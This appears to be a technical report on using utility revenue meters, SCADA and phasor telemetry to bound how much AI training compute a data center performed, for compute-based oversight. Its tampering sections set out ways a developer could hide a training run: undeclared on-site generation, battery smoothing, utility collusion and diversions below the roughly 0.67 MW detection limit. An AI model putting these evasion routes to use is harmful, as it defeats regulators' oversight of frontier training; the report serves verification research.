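# Revenue Metering, SCADA and Synchrophasor Telemetry of Large Data-Center Loads

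## Where a data center's electricity is measured, and by whom

A large data center draws its electricity from the high-voltage grid, and companies other than its operator usually measure it on the way in. The local utility meters it for billing. Control rooms monitor it every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance, and faster instruments at many substations record it so that engineers can reconstruct faults. None of these instruments was installed to monitor computing, but a data center's electricity use rises and falls with the work its machines do. What do grid companies already know about such a site, and could their records reveal that it is training an AI model, a job that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks?

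People concerned with AI oversight look at electricity because a large training run uses a lot of it and the meters usually belong to someone other than the developer. A reading from the utility's meter does not depend on what the developer reports. Most of the published evidence comes from North America, and ownership rules and reporting intervals can differ elsewhere.

### From the transmission line to the servers

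Transmission lines, operating at 230 kilovolts (kV) for example, carry power to a substation where a large site's electrical system connects to the utility's. Engineers call this connection the point of interconnection, and most measurement happens there.

Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Large Loads*, describe the rest of the path for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit association of grid engineers. A transformer lowers the voltage to between 11 and 15 kV, and a network at that level carries power around the site. Backup generators also connect to this network. More transformers lower the voltage to about 400 volts for the server halls, and power supplies in the racks convert the alternating current to 54-volt direct current. The cooling plant draws on the same incoming feed.

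Between the low-voltage transformer and the racks, most data centers place an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of converters and batteries that powers the servers during short interruptions. In very large facilities, the batteries last one or two minutes. If grid voltage has not recovered by then, the generators take over, and they usually have to run for at least 20 to 30 minutes before the site can return to grid power. On the grid side, the transfer to backup power appears as a loss of demand.

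Sites built mainly for AI training often leave out the UPS for their servers. Training software saves its progress at intervals, so a power failure erases only the work since the last save, and Meier and colleagues report that the batteries would cost more than that work is worth. Layouts are also changing, and the chipmaker Nvidia has proposed converting 13.8 kV alternating current directly to 800-volt direct current at the edge of the building. All of this equipment is on the customer's side of the point of interconnection, so the utility's instruments stay where they are.

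Those instruments measure small, proportional copies of the high-voltage line's voltage and current, which instrument transformers produce. PG&E, a California utility, has a design standard for the transformers used in revenue metering at 34.5 kV and above. The *Metering Application Guide* (2024) of the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, allows the meter to be on the agency's land or the customer's. In Houston, CenterPoint Energy specifies the transformers used for telemetry and protection in a customer's substation, and puts its own locks in series with the customer's so that its staff can open the gates.

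Other equipment in the substation gathers readings for the control room. Some utilities also install phasor measurement units (PMUs), which report voltage and current many times a second, at the point of interconnection, and fault recorders belong on the high-voltage side of the main transformer, according to *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from NERC, the North American reliability body.

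Instruments at the point of interconnection miss some of what happens inside the facility. One operator told Meier and colleagues that its 40 UPS units began to oscillate during a test in which it ran its servers up to full load. The oscillation appeared only on the facility's side of the point of interconnection.

### The quantities on the record

Voltage is the electrical pressure between two conductors, and current is the flow of charge through them. Together they determine power, the rate at which a load uses energy at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) for large sites. Energy is power added up over time, so a site that draws a steady 100 MW for an hour uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh).

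A meter at the boundary measures the combined electricity use of the servers and everything that supports them. The usual way to separate the two is power usage effectiveness, the facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of about 1.56 and a figure of 1.09 for Google's own sites. If the meter reads 100 MW, computing uses about 64 MW at the first ratio and about 92 MW at the second, so an outsider who does not know the ratio can badly misjudge the computing load.

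On an alternating-current grid, voltage and current both reverse direction many times a second, and they do not always keep in step. If the current is out of step with the voltage by an angle $\varphi$, then in each of the three phases

$$P = VI\cos\varphi, \qquad Q = VI\sin\varphi$$

where $V$ and $I$ are effective (root-mean-square) values. $P$ is active power, which does the work of running chips and fans. $Q$ is reactive power, in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), which flows back and forth between grid and load and supports the voltage. A site that draws 100 MW with a $\cos\varphi$ of 0.95 also exchanges about 33 MVAr with the grid.

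Engineers often give voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its normal value, so they can compare equipment at different voltage levels. On a 230 kV line, 207 kV is 0.90 per unit. Grid frequency is the number of full cycles a second, 60 hertz (Hz) in North America. It rises when generators produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less, so the sudden loss of a very large load raises it. Hertz can also describe how often a data center's power swings up and down. A swing that repeats every 2.5 seconds has a frequency of 0.4 Hz, while the grid continues at 60 Hz.

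### Who measures, and who may ask

The utility delivers electricity to the customer and sends the bill. The transmission owner, often the same company, owns the high-voltage lines and substations and sets the technical terms for connecting to them. Dominion Energy Virginia sets out its terms in *Facility Interconnection Requirements* (2026), which reached its 26th revision in April 2026. A regional transmission organization (RTO) runs the grid and the wholesale power market across many utilities' areas. Dominion Energy describes PJM, the RTO that covers Virginia, as doing both. ERCOT does the same in most of Texas.

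NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces reliability standards but does not run a grid or read meters. Its powers over data centers are not yet settled. NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (May 4, 2026) required grid companies to report by August 3 on how they were dealing with computational loads, NERC's term for data centers, AI facilities and cryptocurrency mines. It did not require them to take the actions it listed. At that time NERC was also working to register the owners of these loads. The draft threshold was 20 MW of demand, a 60 kV connection and more than 1 MW of computing equipment.

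The same alert advises planners to find out what each facility is for, with AI training as one of the categories. The guideline also recommends that operators disclose what portion of their load is AI training and whether a site shares a training job with data centers connected elsewhere. A planner may therefore know that a site trains AI models because the customer reported it on a form. This information is useful to the grid but, unlike a meter reading, it relies on the customer's word.

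Measurement requirements for data centers vary considerably by location. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compares the published requirements of seven American utilities and grid operators. ERCOT requires readings at least every ten seconds. Dominion requires permanent power-quality meters at the point of interconnection. Southern Company must own the unit that sends readings to its control room, and may add PMUs and fault recorders. AEP, based in Ohio, asks for reliable telemetry without prescribing how to send it.

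The utility does not always own the billing meter. PG&E maintains and reads the meters of customers who buy both power and delivery from it, and in most cases owns them. Customers who buy their power from another supplier may own the meter themselves, and the supplier may hire someone else to maintain and read it. This somewhat weakens the argument that the billing meter is useful for oversight because it is independent of the data center, so who owns and reads the meter would need to be checked at each site. A meter at the point of interconnection also does not record power that a site generates for itself behind that point.

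### What a reporting interval hides

A billing meter records the total energy that passes through it during each interval. The total is accurate, but it doesn't show how power rose and fell within the interval.

An instrument that reports separate readings $r$ times a second can show an oscillation properly only if the oscillation's frequency is below $r/2$. Anything faster appears at a false, lower frequency, because the readings catch each swing at a different stage and together trace a slower wave. This effect, called aliasing, distorted a phasor record of a cryptocurrency mine in Texas in October 2024. For a device that reports 30 times a second, the limit is 15 Hz. Sampling can also distort oscillations just below the limit. PAC World, a trade magazine, describes an oscillation very close to 15 Hz that appeared in 30-per-second records as a wave that swelled and faded. Engineers could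 still detect it, with some loss of accuracy.

*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026) notes that the half-rate rule strictly applies to sampling a raw signal, whereas a PMU computes each report from many raw samples. The study still finds the rule a fair practical guide. It also gives the reporting rates for the three faster instruments in this table. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the system that brings substation readings to a control room.

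| Instrument | Time resolution | What it records | Original purpose | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval revenue meter | One total every 5, 15, 30 or 60 minutes | Energy, often reactive energy too | Billing and market settlement | Utility, or a metering company |
| SCADA telemetry | A reading every 1 to 5 seconds, slower in some areas | Active and reactive power, voltage, current, breaker positions | Running the grid from a control room | Transmission owner and RTO |
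| Phasor measurement unit | 30, 60 or 120 reports a second | Size and angle of voltage and current, with a common time stamp; frequency | Tracking slow oscillations across wide areas, about 0.1 to 2 Hz | Transmission owner, often shared with the RTO |
| Waveform recorder, such as a digital fault recorder | Usually thousands of samples a second, mostly saved only when a disturbance triggers it | The voltage and current waves themselves | Working out what happened in a fault | Transmission owner, sometimes the data center |

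To illustrate the differences, suppose a data center averages 100 MW and its demand swings smoothly between 94 and 106 MW, a range of 12 MW, once every 2.5 seconds (0.4 Hz). *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) reports swings of 10 to 15 MW at the same frequency at a 100 MW site in Virginia. AI training can produce swings like this because its chips work in "tightly coordinated cycles" (Jenkins, 2026, *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, a US Department of Energy article).

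The hourly record for the hypothetical site shows 100 MWh, the same as for a perfectly steady load, even though the load swings 1,440 times in that hour. A 15-minute meter doesn't show the swings either. It records 25 MWh, an average of 100 MW over 360 swings. Even if the interval began or ended halfway through a swing, the average would change by only about 5 kilowatts.

A scan every four seconds shows the load swinging, but too slowly. If the first reading falls on a peak, the sequence in megawatts is 106, 95.1, 101.9, 101.9, 95.1 and 106. The simplest wave through those points has a ten-second period, four times the real one. With a five-second scan, exactly two swings fit between readings, so every reading is the same and the operator sees a flat line somewhere from 94 to 106 MW, depending on when the scan began. Real scans are not perfectly evenly spaced, so the readings would usually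 scatter irregularly within that range. An operator could tell that the load was unsteady but could not time the swings. The 0.4 Hz swing falls below the half-rate limit only at one reading a second, the fast end of the usual SCADA range.

The 30-per-second phasor record contains 75 reports for every swing, enough to show the 2.5-second period, the 12 MW range, and any change in either from one minute to the next. A waveform recorder would add little for a swing this slow, but it becomes necessary for oscillations near or above 15 Hz.

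## Interval revenue meters and the energy record

The billing meter has to measure energy very accurately because the customer pays for every megawatt-hour. Its record is the natural starting point for estimating a data center's electricity use. With a few assumptions about the chips inside, the record can also be used to calculate an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done.

ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) describes in detail the equipment for meters that ERCOT reads itself, mostly at power plants and at sites where generators and loads share a connection. For most other large customers in Texas, the utility reads the meter and passes the data on under *Section 10* (2025), the metering chapter of ERCOT's market rules. The measurement is much the same in both cases.

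### How the meter measures energy

The meter measures reduced signals from the instrument transformers. In ERCOT's specification, a current transformer delivers 5 amperes when the line carries the transformer's rated current, and a voltage transformer typically delivers 115 or 69 volts.

Suppose a site draws 100 MW at 230 kV with a power factor ($\cos\varphi$) of 0.95. Each of the three phases carries about 264 amperes at about 132,800 volts to ground. If the current transformers divide the current by 80 and the voltage transformers divide the voltage by 2,000, the meter receives 3.3 amperes and 66 volts on each phase. By the power formula, those signals correspond to a three-phase total of 625 watts. Multiplying that by 80 and by 2,000 gives the site's 100 MW.

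The meter samples the voltage and current many times in each cycle, multiplies each pair of samples and adds up the products:

$$E = N_V N_I \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T} (v_a i_a + v_b i_b + v_c i_c)\,dt$$

Here $E$ is the energy in one interval of length $T$, $N_V$ and $N_I$ are the transformer ratios, and $v$ and $i$ are the instantaneous voltage and current that reach the meter on phases $a$, $b$ and $c$. A wrong ratio in the meter's program makes every reading wrong by the same proportion. ERCOT therefore asks utilities for their multiplier calculations and photographs of the transformers' nameplates.

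According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the engineer André Blondel worked out in 1893 that a meter needs one measuring element fewer than the circuit has wires. A supply with three phase wires and a neutral therefore needs a meter with three elements.

Some meters record energy as a count of pulses, each worth a fixed amount. At 10 kWh a pulse, a steady 100 MW load produces 2,500 pulses in 15 minutes. Other meters store kilowatt-hours directly. ERCOT requires memory for at least 45 days of 15-minute readings, after which new readings overwrite the oldest.

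The meters in ERCOT's guide record active and reactive energy in each direction on separate channels. A utility can use these readings to calculate the average power factor for any interval. For example, 25 MWh of active energy and 8.2 MVArh of reactive energy give a power factor of 0.95. Utilities may use spare channels for other quantities, such as voltage. The meters also log events, including clock changes, reprogramming, loss of their own power supply, and a phase voltage below a set point between 75% and 85% of normal.

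### How large the error is

ANSI's accuracy classes for these meters are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A class 0.2 meter reads within 0.2% of the true value at full load. The classes come from ANSI C12.20, which has since been merged into C12.1-2024. ERCOT requires class 0.2 meters, with instrument transformers of class 0.3 or, optionally, 0.15.

A 100 MW site uses 72,000 MWh in 30 days. A 0.2% meter error is 144 MWh. If the current and voltage transformers each add 0.3% in the same direction, the total error is 0.8%, or 576 MWh. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their root sum of squares is about 0.47%, or 338 MWh. Class 0.15 transformers reduce these two totals to 360 and 210 MWh.

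These figures apply near full load. Current transformers that suit a finished campus may be less accurate while only one hall is running. ERCOT tells utilities to consider minimum as well as peak load when they choose a transformer. It accepts that the smallest loads at some older sites may be outside the transformer's demonstrated accuracy range.

If the utility bills at the high-voltage side of a transformer but meters at the low-voltage side, the meter does not record the energy that the transformer loses as heat. The utility can program the meter to add it. In ERCOT's worked example, a transformer rated at 12 megavolt-amperes loses 22 kilowatts whenever it is energized and another 51 kilowatts at full load. The combined loss is about 0.6% of the transformer's rating, which is more than the meter's permitted error.

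Equipment failures can cause far larger errors. If one of three current transformers fails, the meter records about two-thirds of the true energy. In ERCOT's example, staff use test reports to confirm that the three phases normally carry equal power, then multiply a reading of 20 MWh by 1.5 to get the true 30 MWh.

### Collection, estimation and settlement

When ERCOT polls a meter, it corrects the clock if it has drifted too far, retrieves the interval data and then validates them, according to its *Section 11* (2024). Utilities validate the data from the meters they read, and ERCOT does not repeat those checks. ERCOT requires utilities to submit the data at least monthly and to keep the meters' clocks within 5% of the interval, or 45 seconds for a 15-minute interval. A clock error of that size shifts a little energy between neighboring intervals when the load changes, but does not affect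 the interval readings for a steady load.

When readings are missing from a meter that ERCOT polls, ERCOT uses a backup meter, or estimates the readings if the backup has failed too. The guide gives an example in which lightning destroys both meters at a power plant but the SCADA signals remain available. In an earlier period, those signals added up to 30 MWh while the billing meter recorded 26 MWh, so ERCOT multiplies the SCADA data by 26/30. A SCADA total of 35 MWh during the gap becomes an estimate of about 30.3 MWh. Someone using the record to study a data center would need to know which intervals are estimates. Texas utilities must label estimated readings when they submit them.

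Interval length depends on the market and the tariff. ERCOT settles in 15-minute intervals. ERCOT's *Section 18* (2026) requires an interval recorder at any site with a peak above 700 kilowatts or a supply voltage above 60 kV, so large data centers fall well within the rule. New and replacement recorders must also be able to record five-minute intervals.

PJM moved from hourly to five-minute settlement on April 1, 2018 (PJM, 2018). Not all billing meters had to switch to five-minute readings. PJM's review of the rule changes described using telemetry to divide generators' hourly meter readings into five-minute amounts, or letting companies submit five-minute meter data instead (PJM, 2017).

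In Virginia, Dominion Energy sends PJM hourly figures for its customers. According to its *Hourly Energy Settlement*, the utility submits a first estimate after two business days and a correction 60 days after the end of the month. For a customer with an interval meter, Dominion uses the metered load and adds a percentage for line losses. The sum for all customers still differs from the energy that entered the area because of theft, meter errors and rounding. Dominion assigns that difference only to customers without interval meters, so it does not distort a data center's figures. Dominion then reports totals for each electricity supplier, so PJM's settlement data do not necessarily identify an individual site.

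Dominion Energy's *Schedule 5*, a general tariff that also covers small customers, defines monthly demand as the highest average load in any 30-minute interval. OpenEI, a public rate database, lists a Dominion tariff for larger customers, *Large General Service Secondary (Schedule 10)*, that uses 30-minute averages to decide who qualifies. A customer must have reached 500 kilowatts in at least three of the previous 12 months. Averaging hides short peaks. If a 100 MW site jumps to 130 MW for two minutes, its 30-minute demand is only 102 MW.

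### One meter, several buildings

A campus may have several supply lines, and the utility can total their readings interval by interval. Adding the lines' monthly peaks instead can overstate the campus peak because the lines may peak at different times. For example, two lines that each peak at 60 MW may never deliver 120 MW together.

Engineers can also join the outputs of several current transformers so that one meter measures the combined load. ERCOT advises against this but allows it. The record then contains only the total, and nobody can recover the separate loads from it.

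The opposite problem can arise in Texas, where ERCOT allows a retail customer with a load above 1 MW to divide one meter's signal among as many as four accounts. The customer chooses the shares, which must all be positive, and each account can have a different supplier. The utility checks that the shares add up to the main meter's reading, but ERCOT does not receive that meter's data. A supplier with one of the four accounts could see a smooth 20 MW load and learn little from it about the 100 MW site.

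On-site generation creates a larger gap, because the meter records only the net flow between the site and the grid. If a data center uses 100 MW and its own gas turbines produce 60 MW, the meter records 40 MW. Over 90 days at those levels, the meter records 86 GWh, although the site uses 216 GWh. If the turbines produce more than the site uses during an interval, the site appears as a generator in that interval.

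Texas rules limit which sites can have their generation and load netted for settlement. The simplest qualifying arrangement has a single connection to the grid. Separate connections can qualify if they share a switchyard, lie no more than 400 yards apart and have enough generation behind them to serve all of the site's load. ERCOT publishes a list of generators on such private networks, with their capacities, and updates it at least monthly. The list omits customer-specific information about the loads. An outsider can therefore learn that a site has 60 MW of generators but not how much power they produced or what used it.

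A rule change that was still awaiting implementation in April 2025 would fill part of this gap. It requires a separate meter for each "controllable load resource" (a load that changes its demand on ERCOT's instructions) behind a generator's connection. Everyone who uses energy behind the connection must first consent in writing. The rule would not give a separate meter to a data center that does not sign up as a controllable load resource.

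### What the energy record shows

With readings from all of a site's meters, an analyst can see when the site first drew power and how fast its load grew. A new hall usually appears as a lasting rise in the interval readings, but heavier use of an existing hall might look the same. The record also gives the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. A site that uses 72,000 MWh in 30 days and peaks at 106 MW has a load factor of 0.94.

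Long flat stretches in the readings are easy to find and show that total demand was steady from one interval to the next. Cooling can hide a steady computing load because chillers use more power on hot afternoons, so an analyst would need to compare the readings with the weather. On-site batteries can instead make an unsteady load look flat.

Interval data also show interruptions, though with some ambiguity. A meter flags an interval if its own supply voltage fails for more than three seconds. When a data center switches to its batteries and generators after a brief voltage dip, the meter may keep its power and raise no flag, so the interruption appears only as a drop in energy. If a 100 MW site leaves the grid completely at 10:05 and returns at 10:35, the three 15-minute readings from 10:00 are 8.3, 0 and 16.7 MWh. Partial reductions in the first and third intervals could produce the same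 readings, so the readings do not establish exactly when the site left and returned.

Interval totals hide the fast cycles of a training run. They also do not separate one tenant's servers from another's, or training from answering users' requests. Utilities use the record to estimate what a customer would have drawn without a request to cut demand, but that estimate also covers only the amount of power.

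### From energy to computation

Energy can still put a limit on computation. A site that draws 100 MW for 90 days uses 216 GWh, or about $7.8 \times 10^{14}$ joules. If its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.2, about $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ joules go to computing.

Suppose also that each accelerator, the specialized chip that does most AI computing, accounts for 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and network is included. The site can run about 59,500 of them. Nvidia's H100 has a rated peak of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and training software might achieve 40% of that peak. The total is

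$$C = \frac{E}{\text{PUE}} \times \frac{R\,u}{p} = \frac{7.8 \times 10^{14}}{1.2} \times \frac{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4}{1{,}400} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{26}$$

where $R$ is the peak rate, $u$ is the share of it achieved (the utilization) and $p$ is the power per accelerator in watts.

Newer chips perform more operations with the same energy. Nvidia's GB200 systems deliver roughly 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second per accelerator. If each accelerator draws 2 kilowatts, including its supporting equipment, the same 216 GWh allows about $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the GB200 row, which changes both speed and power.

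| Assumption | Operations from 216 GWh ($\times 10^{26}$) |
|---|---|
| H100 calculation above | 1.8 |
| PUE of 1.09 | 2.0 |
| PUE of 1.56 | 1.4 |
| 1.6 kilowatts per accelerator | 1.6 |
| 30% utilization | 1.4 |
| 50% utilization | 2.3 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 3.7 |
| GB200 at 2 kilowatts | 3.2 |
| Half of the computing goes to other work | 0.9 |

The estimate changes much more when several factors differ at once. For the same metered energy, an H100 site with a PUE of 1.56, 30% utilization and 1.6 kilowatts per accelerator could perform about $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations, while a GB200 site with a PUE of 1.09, 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic could perform about $8.9 \times 10^{26}$. A meter error below 1% hardly matters compared with this nearly tenfold range, and knowing which chips the site has would improve the estimate far more than a better meter would.

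Each of these results is an upper bound, under its assumptions, on any single training run that the site's metered energy could have powered. A run would reach the bound only if it occupied every accelerator for all 90 days. Experiments, idle machines and serving users all lower the true figure, and the site might have trained nothing. The bound fails if the site generated some of its own power. Bounding a run that spans several data centers requires adding up the energy used at all of them.

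The 40% utilization figure is a guess about normal practice. A stricter bound would assume full utilization and no cooling overhead, which raises the H100 figure to about $5.5 \times 10^{26}$.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold for a frontier model at $10^{26}$ operations. At the H100 rate above, a 100 MW site could pass the European threshold in about five days and the Californian one in about seven weeks. GB200 systems would shorten these times to about three days and four weeks.

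Over 90 days, a GB200 site could reach $10^{25}$ operations by drawing a steady load of about 3 MW, and $10^{26}$ by drawing about 31 MW. An energy record is therefore better at ruling out the higher threshold than the lower one. A site that used less than 10 GWh in total could not have reached $10^{26}$ on GB200 systems, even with 8-bit arithmetic, full utilization and no cooling overhead.

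## How revenue metering is protected against tampering

An upper limit on a site's computing is only as reliable as the energy readings behind it, and the customer may have a reason to falsify them. The usual reason is to lower the bill, since a customer whose meter records only 90 of every 100 MWh pays for 90. A developer concealing a large training run would want the site to look smaller than it is, and might be willing to pay for all the energy it used. It might also want to hide timing, such as when a run started or how long the load stayed flat, in which case the monthly total could be accurate while the individual interval readings were false.

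Utilities built most of their safeguards to prevent theft. These safeguards also work against someone who tampers with a meter to hide a load's size, because energy that bypasses the meter is missing from the utility's accounts whatever the motive. They are weaker against tampering that falsifies only when energy was used, because the monthly totals would still be correct.

### Who controls the equipment

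Under ERCOT's market rules, the utility installs, controls and maintains the instrument transformers, the wiring and usually the meter. Texas lets some customers choose another owner for the meter, but not where ERCOT reads it directly. Whoever owns the meter, the utility keeps the password that can change the billing settings. The state's *Substantive Rules Applicable to Electric Service Providers* (2007) also make the utility responsible for the security of the billing data.

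ERCOT supplies uniquely numbered seals for the meters it reads itself, and a trained utility inspector puts them on each meter and its test switches (ERCOT, 2024). Technicians use the switches to disconnect a meter from its normal signals and apply test signals, so someone could use an unsealed switch to tamper with the metering. A broken seal or a wrong number is evidence that someone opened the equipment, though a seal can't prevent it. The utility must give ERCOT five business days' notice of planned maintenance. ERCOT recommends that, after the work, the utility ask it to poll the meter again and verify the load.

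ERCOT requires each meter to have at least two passwords, one of them read-only. Passwords must be at least four characters long, which is short for a device that may record millions of dollars' worth of electricity a month. Utilities may not give the programming password to any company that trades in the market. In Houston, CenterPoint Energy's *specification for remote telemetry of interconnections* bars customers from receiving live revenue-meter readings through the utility's SCADA unit or a direct connection.

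### Logs, tests and comparisons

The meters in ERCOT's guide log reprogramming, clock changes and every entry into test mode. Test mode suspends normal recording to keep test signals off the bill, so the meter doesn't count the real load while in this mode. It must return to normal after at most an hour without activity. The meter also checks the integrity of its program once a day and whenever someone starts communicating with it.

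Inspectors test revenue meters every year. The reading must be within 0.15% of the true value at full test current and at a tenth of it, and within 0.3% at a power factor of 0.5. Utilities keep the results for at least six years, and ERCOT can audit a site or send someone to watch the test.

Testing the meter shows whether it responds correctly to the signals it receives, but those signals could be false. Inspectors therefore also check the current transformers' circuit each year by adding a known electrical burden, and check the wiring at least every three years. Conventional magnetic transformers need no periodic accuracy test.

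Each time ERCOT collects data, it checks the meter's identity against its database and checks that the interval readings add up to the change in the meter's running total. It also looks for too many zero readings and for unusually large jumps between neighboring intervals. If there is a backup or check meter, ERCOT compares its data with the main meter's. Comparing each interval can reveal falsely timed readings that a monthly total would hide. However, if both meters use the same instrument transformers, a false signal from the transformers will reach both meters, and the comparison won't reveal it.

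Many data centers may not get the protection of a backup meter. ERCOT requires backup meters for generators, for meters used in netting and at points where power flows both ways, but the rule does not mention ordinary loads. The local utility reads and validates the meters on most of those loads. ERCOT also exempts utilities from manually checking interval data for spikes, a check that might have helped to expose false timing.

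A digital signature can show whether a reading has changed since it left the meter. The meter uses a secret key to compute a signature from each reading, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Encryption keeps outsiders from seeing the reading. ERCOT's meter-reading system uses a private network or another link that ERCOT has approved. Neither signatures nor encryption will help if the meter receives a false signal, because the meter will sign or encrypt the wrong number.

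| Class of threat | Safeguards that could reveal it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring ahead of the meter | Seals, inspections, phase-voltage logs, a meter elsewhere on the line | A false signal shared by the main and backup meters |
| Meter configuration | Passwords, event logs, annual tests | A change by someone with permission to make it |
| Communications | Identity checks, running totals, digital signatures | A wrong reading that the meter itself produced |
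| Bypass of the meter | Site inspections, energy balance | A diversion smaller than the measurement error |
| Insiders | Numbered seals, outside audits, witnessed tests | Collusion that includes the auditor |

### Balancing the energy

An energy balance can detect missing energy without showing how it went missing. The utility measures what enters a substation or line, subtracts the losses, and compares the result with the sum of the customers' meters:

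$$D = E_{\text{in}} - L - \sum_k M_k$$

Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the incoming energy, $L$ is the energy lost as heat in lines and transformers, and $M_k$ is the reading of customer $k$'s meter. With perfect measurements, $D$ would be the unmetered energy. ERCOT describes a similar subtraction for a power plant with three generators. If lightning destroys both meters on one of them, staff can subtract the other two generators' output from the reading for the whole site.

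The smallest detectable diversion depends on the errors in each measurement. Suppose a 100 MW data center has its own 230 kV line, with the billing meter at the customer's end and a second meter, with separate instrument transformers, at the utility's end. If the errors of the meter and its transformers are independent, they combine to about 0.47% at each end.

Line losses are predictable. In ERCOT's sample calculation, a 7.36-mile line has a resistance of 4.36 ohms in each conductor. At the 264 amperes a 100 MW site would draw, the three conductors of such a line would lose $3I^2R$, or about 0.91 MW. If the utility knows that loss to within 10%, the error in the balance, in megawatts, is

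$$\sqrt{0.47^2 + 0.47^2 + 0.09^2} \approx 0.67$$

A diversion larger than about 0.67 MW, or 480 MWh over 30 days, would therefore be detectable. If every error were at its limit and all of them helped hide the diversion, the smallest detectable diversion would rise to about 1.7 MW.

Collecting more data wouldn't necessarily lower these figures, because a transformer that reads 0.3% low this month will probably do the same next month. But steady errors make changes easier to see. If the two ends have differed by 0.4% for a year and the gap suddenly grows to 0.7%, the utility has reason to investigate even though both meters may still be within tolerance. A diversion present from the first day would not cause such a change.

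For AI oversight, these are small amounts of power. Under the assumptions of the earlier GB200 estimate, a data center hiding a load of 0.67 MW could use it to perform about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations in 90 days, a fifth of the European Union's $10^{25}$ threshold. A hidden load of 1.7 MW would reach about half the threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilization and more efficient cooling, 1.7 MW could be enough to pass the European threshold but not California's $10^{26}$.

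A shared substation is harder to check. Suppose one supplies an average of 100 MW to thousands of homes and businesses, and the utility estimates its losses at 5 MW, give or take 1 MW. With an error of 0.47% in the incoming measurement, the smallest diversion the utility could detect is about 1.1 MW, assuming that errors in the customers' meters mostly cancel out. A dozen thefts of 80 kW each would go unnoticed. If a larger gap appeared, the utility still wouldn't know which customer was responsible, and unmetered street lights could account for part of it.

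On a dedicated line, any missing energy points to one customer. Bypassing the meter at 230 kV would also require high-voltage equipment where utility crews work, and that equipment would be much harder to hide than a connection to a neighborhood line.

A balance over a whole region is much less sensitive. If the region averages 50,000 MW, a missing 100 MW is 0.2% of the total, about the permitted error of a single good meter. SCADA readings from a site's own substation are a more useful second measurement, although they are less accurate than the billing meter.

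### Electricity theft by cryptocurrency mines

Between 2020 and August 2025, 13,827 premises in Malaysia illegally used electricity to mine cryptocurrency, mostly bitcoin, according to Eng, in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost 4.57 billion ringgit to this theft. *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* gives the loss as about US$1.11 billion, which works out to roughly $80,000 per premises.

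Malaysian police worked with energy regulators and anti-graft authorities on raids in 2025, DW reported. From 2022 to May 2026, the authorities carried out 3,049 raids, seized 75,578 cryptocurrency mining machines and arrested 629 people, according to the deputy home minister in ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). Malaysia has no specific law on cryptocurrency mining, but its Electricity Supply Act makes it an offense to tamper with or bypass a meter.

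These were mostly small sites. The average raid produced about 25 machines. If each used 3.3 kW, a typical site drew about 80 kW, and all the seized machines together drew about 250 MW, as much as a large data center. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, the average loss of $80,000 would pay for a little over a year of mining at such a site. A 100 MW data center that paid nothing for its electricity would cost the utility as much in eight hours.

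Tenaga Nasional has built a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises to guide its inspections. It has also started a pilot project with meters on distribution transformers, which lets it check the energy balance for each small group of customers. If a transformer supplies 200 kilowatts to paying customers and the balance is accurate to 3%, an extra 80 kilowatts for mining would far exceed the 6-kilowatt error. The utility is also installing smart meters to detect interference in real time, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TNB lost RM4.57bil to illegal bitcoin mining since 2020* (2025).

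Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) links illegal mining across the region, not just in Malaysia, to organized crime and strain on national grids. Malaysia's experience shows that a utility can take years to deal with thousands of small thefts on shared lines. That experience is weaker evidence about large data centers, where a single theft would cost far more and there are fewer places to hide it.

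### What the safeguards don't cover

A site that generates some of its own power can hide its total consumption without tampering with the meter. The billing meter correctly records the net flow from the grid, so its seals are intact, it passes accuracy tests and the energy balance closes. To find the output of an undeclared gas turbine, an investigator would need a different measurement, such as the site's gas consumption. On-site batteries can also hide when the site uses power, because the meter accurately records the load after the batteries have smoothed it.

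Texas already has a procedure for checking some measurements that a site's owner makes. Grid batteries need power for supporting equipment such as cooling, and at some sites that power can't be metered separately. The owner may then send readings from its own sensors to the utility's meter. ERCOT requires a company officer to vouch for the method every year and an independent engineer to confirm that it does not understate the load. Regulators could ask for something similar from a data center with its own generators, but they would have to know about the generators.

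Collusion with the utility is a more direct threat to the record, because the utility may hold the programming password, carry out the tests and validate the readings. ERCOT's audits and numbered seals provide an outside check on the meters it reads itself. At meters that utilities read, an affected market participant, such as the site's electricity supplier, has the right to watch a test, subject to state rules. Under-reporting a customer's energy can also expose collusion, because someone else usually has to pay for the difference.

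That financial check disappears if the customer pays in full and the utility helps it mislead outsiders. The utility could keep an accurate record for billing and give an inspector a false copy. Signed readings would make this harder, provided the inspector knew which meter held the signing key and had confirmed that the meter was wired correctly.

If a government controls both the data center and the utility, it may also control the grid operator, the regulator and the police. None of them would then have an independent reason to report a false record. A foreign inspector would need to install and seal a separate instrument on the line, and would still have to look for generators on the data center's side of it.

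## Substation telemetry and the control-room view

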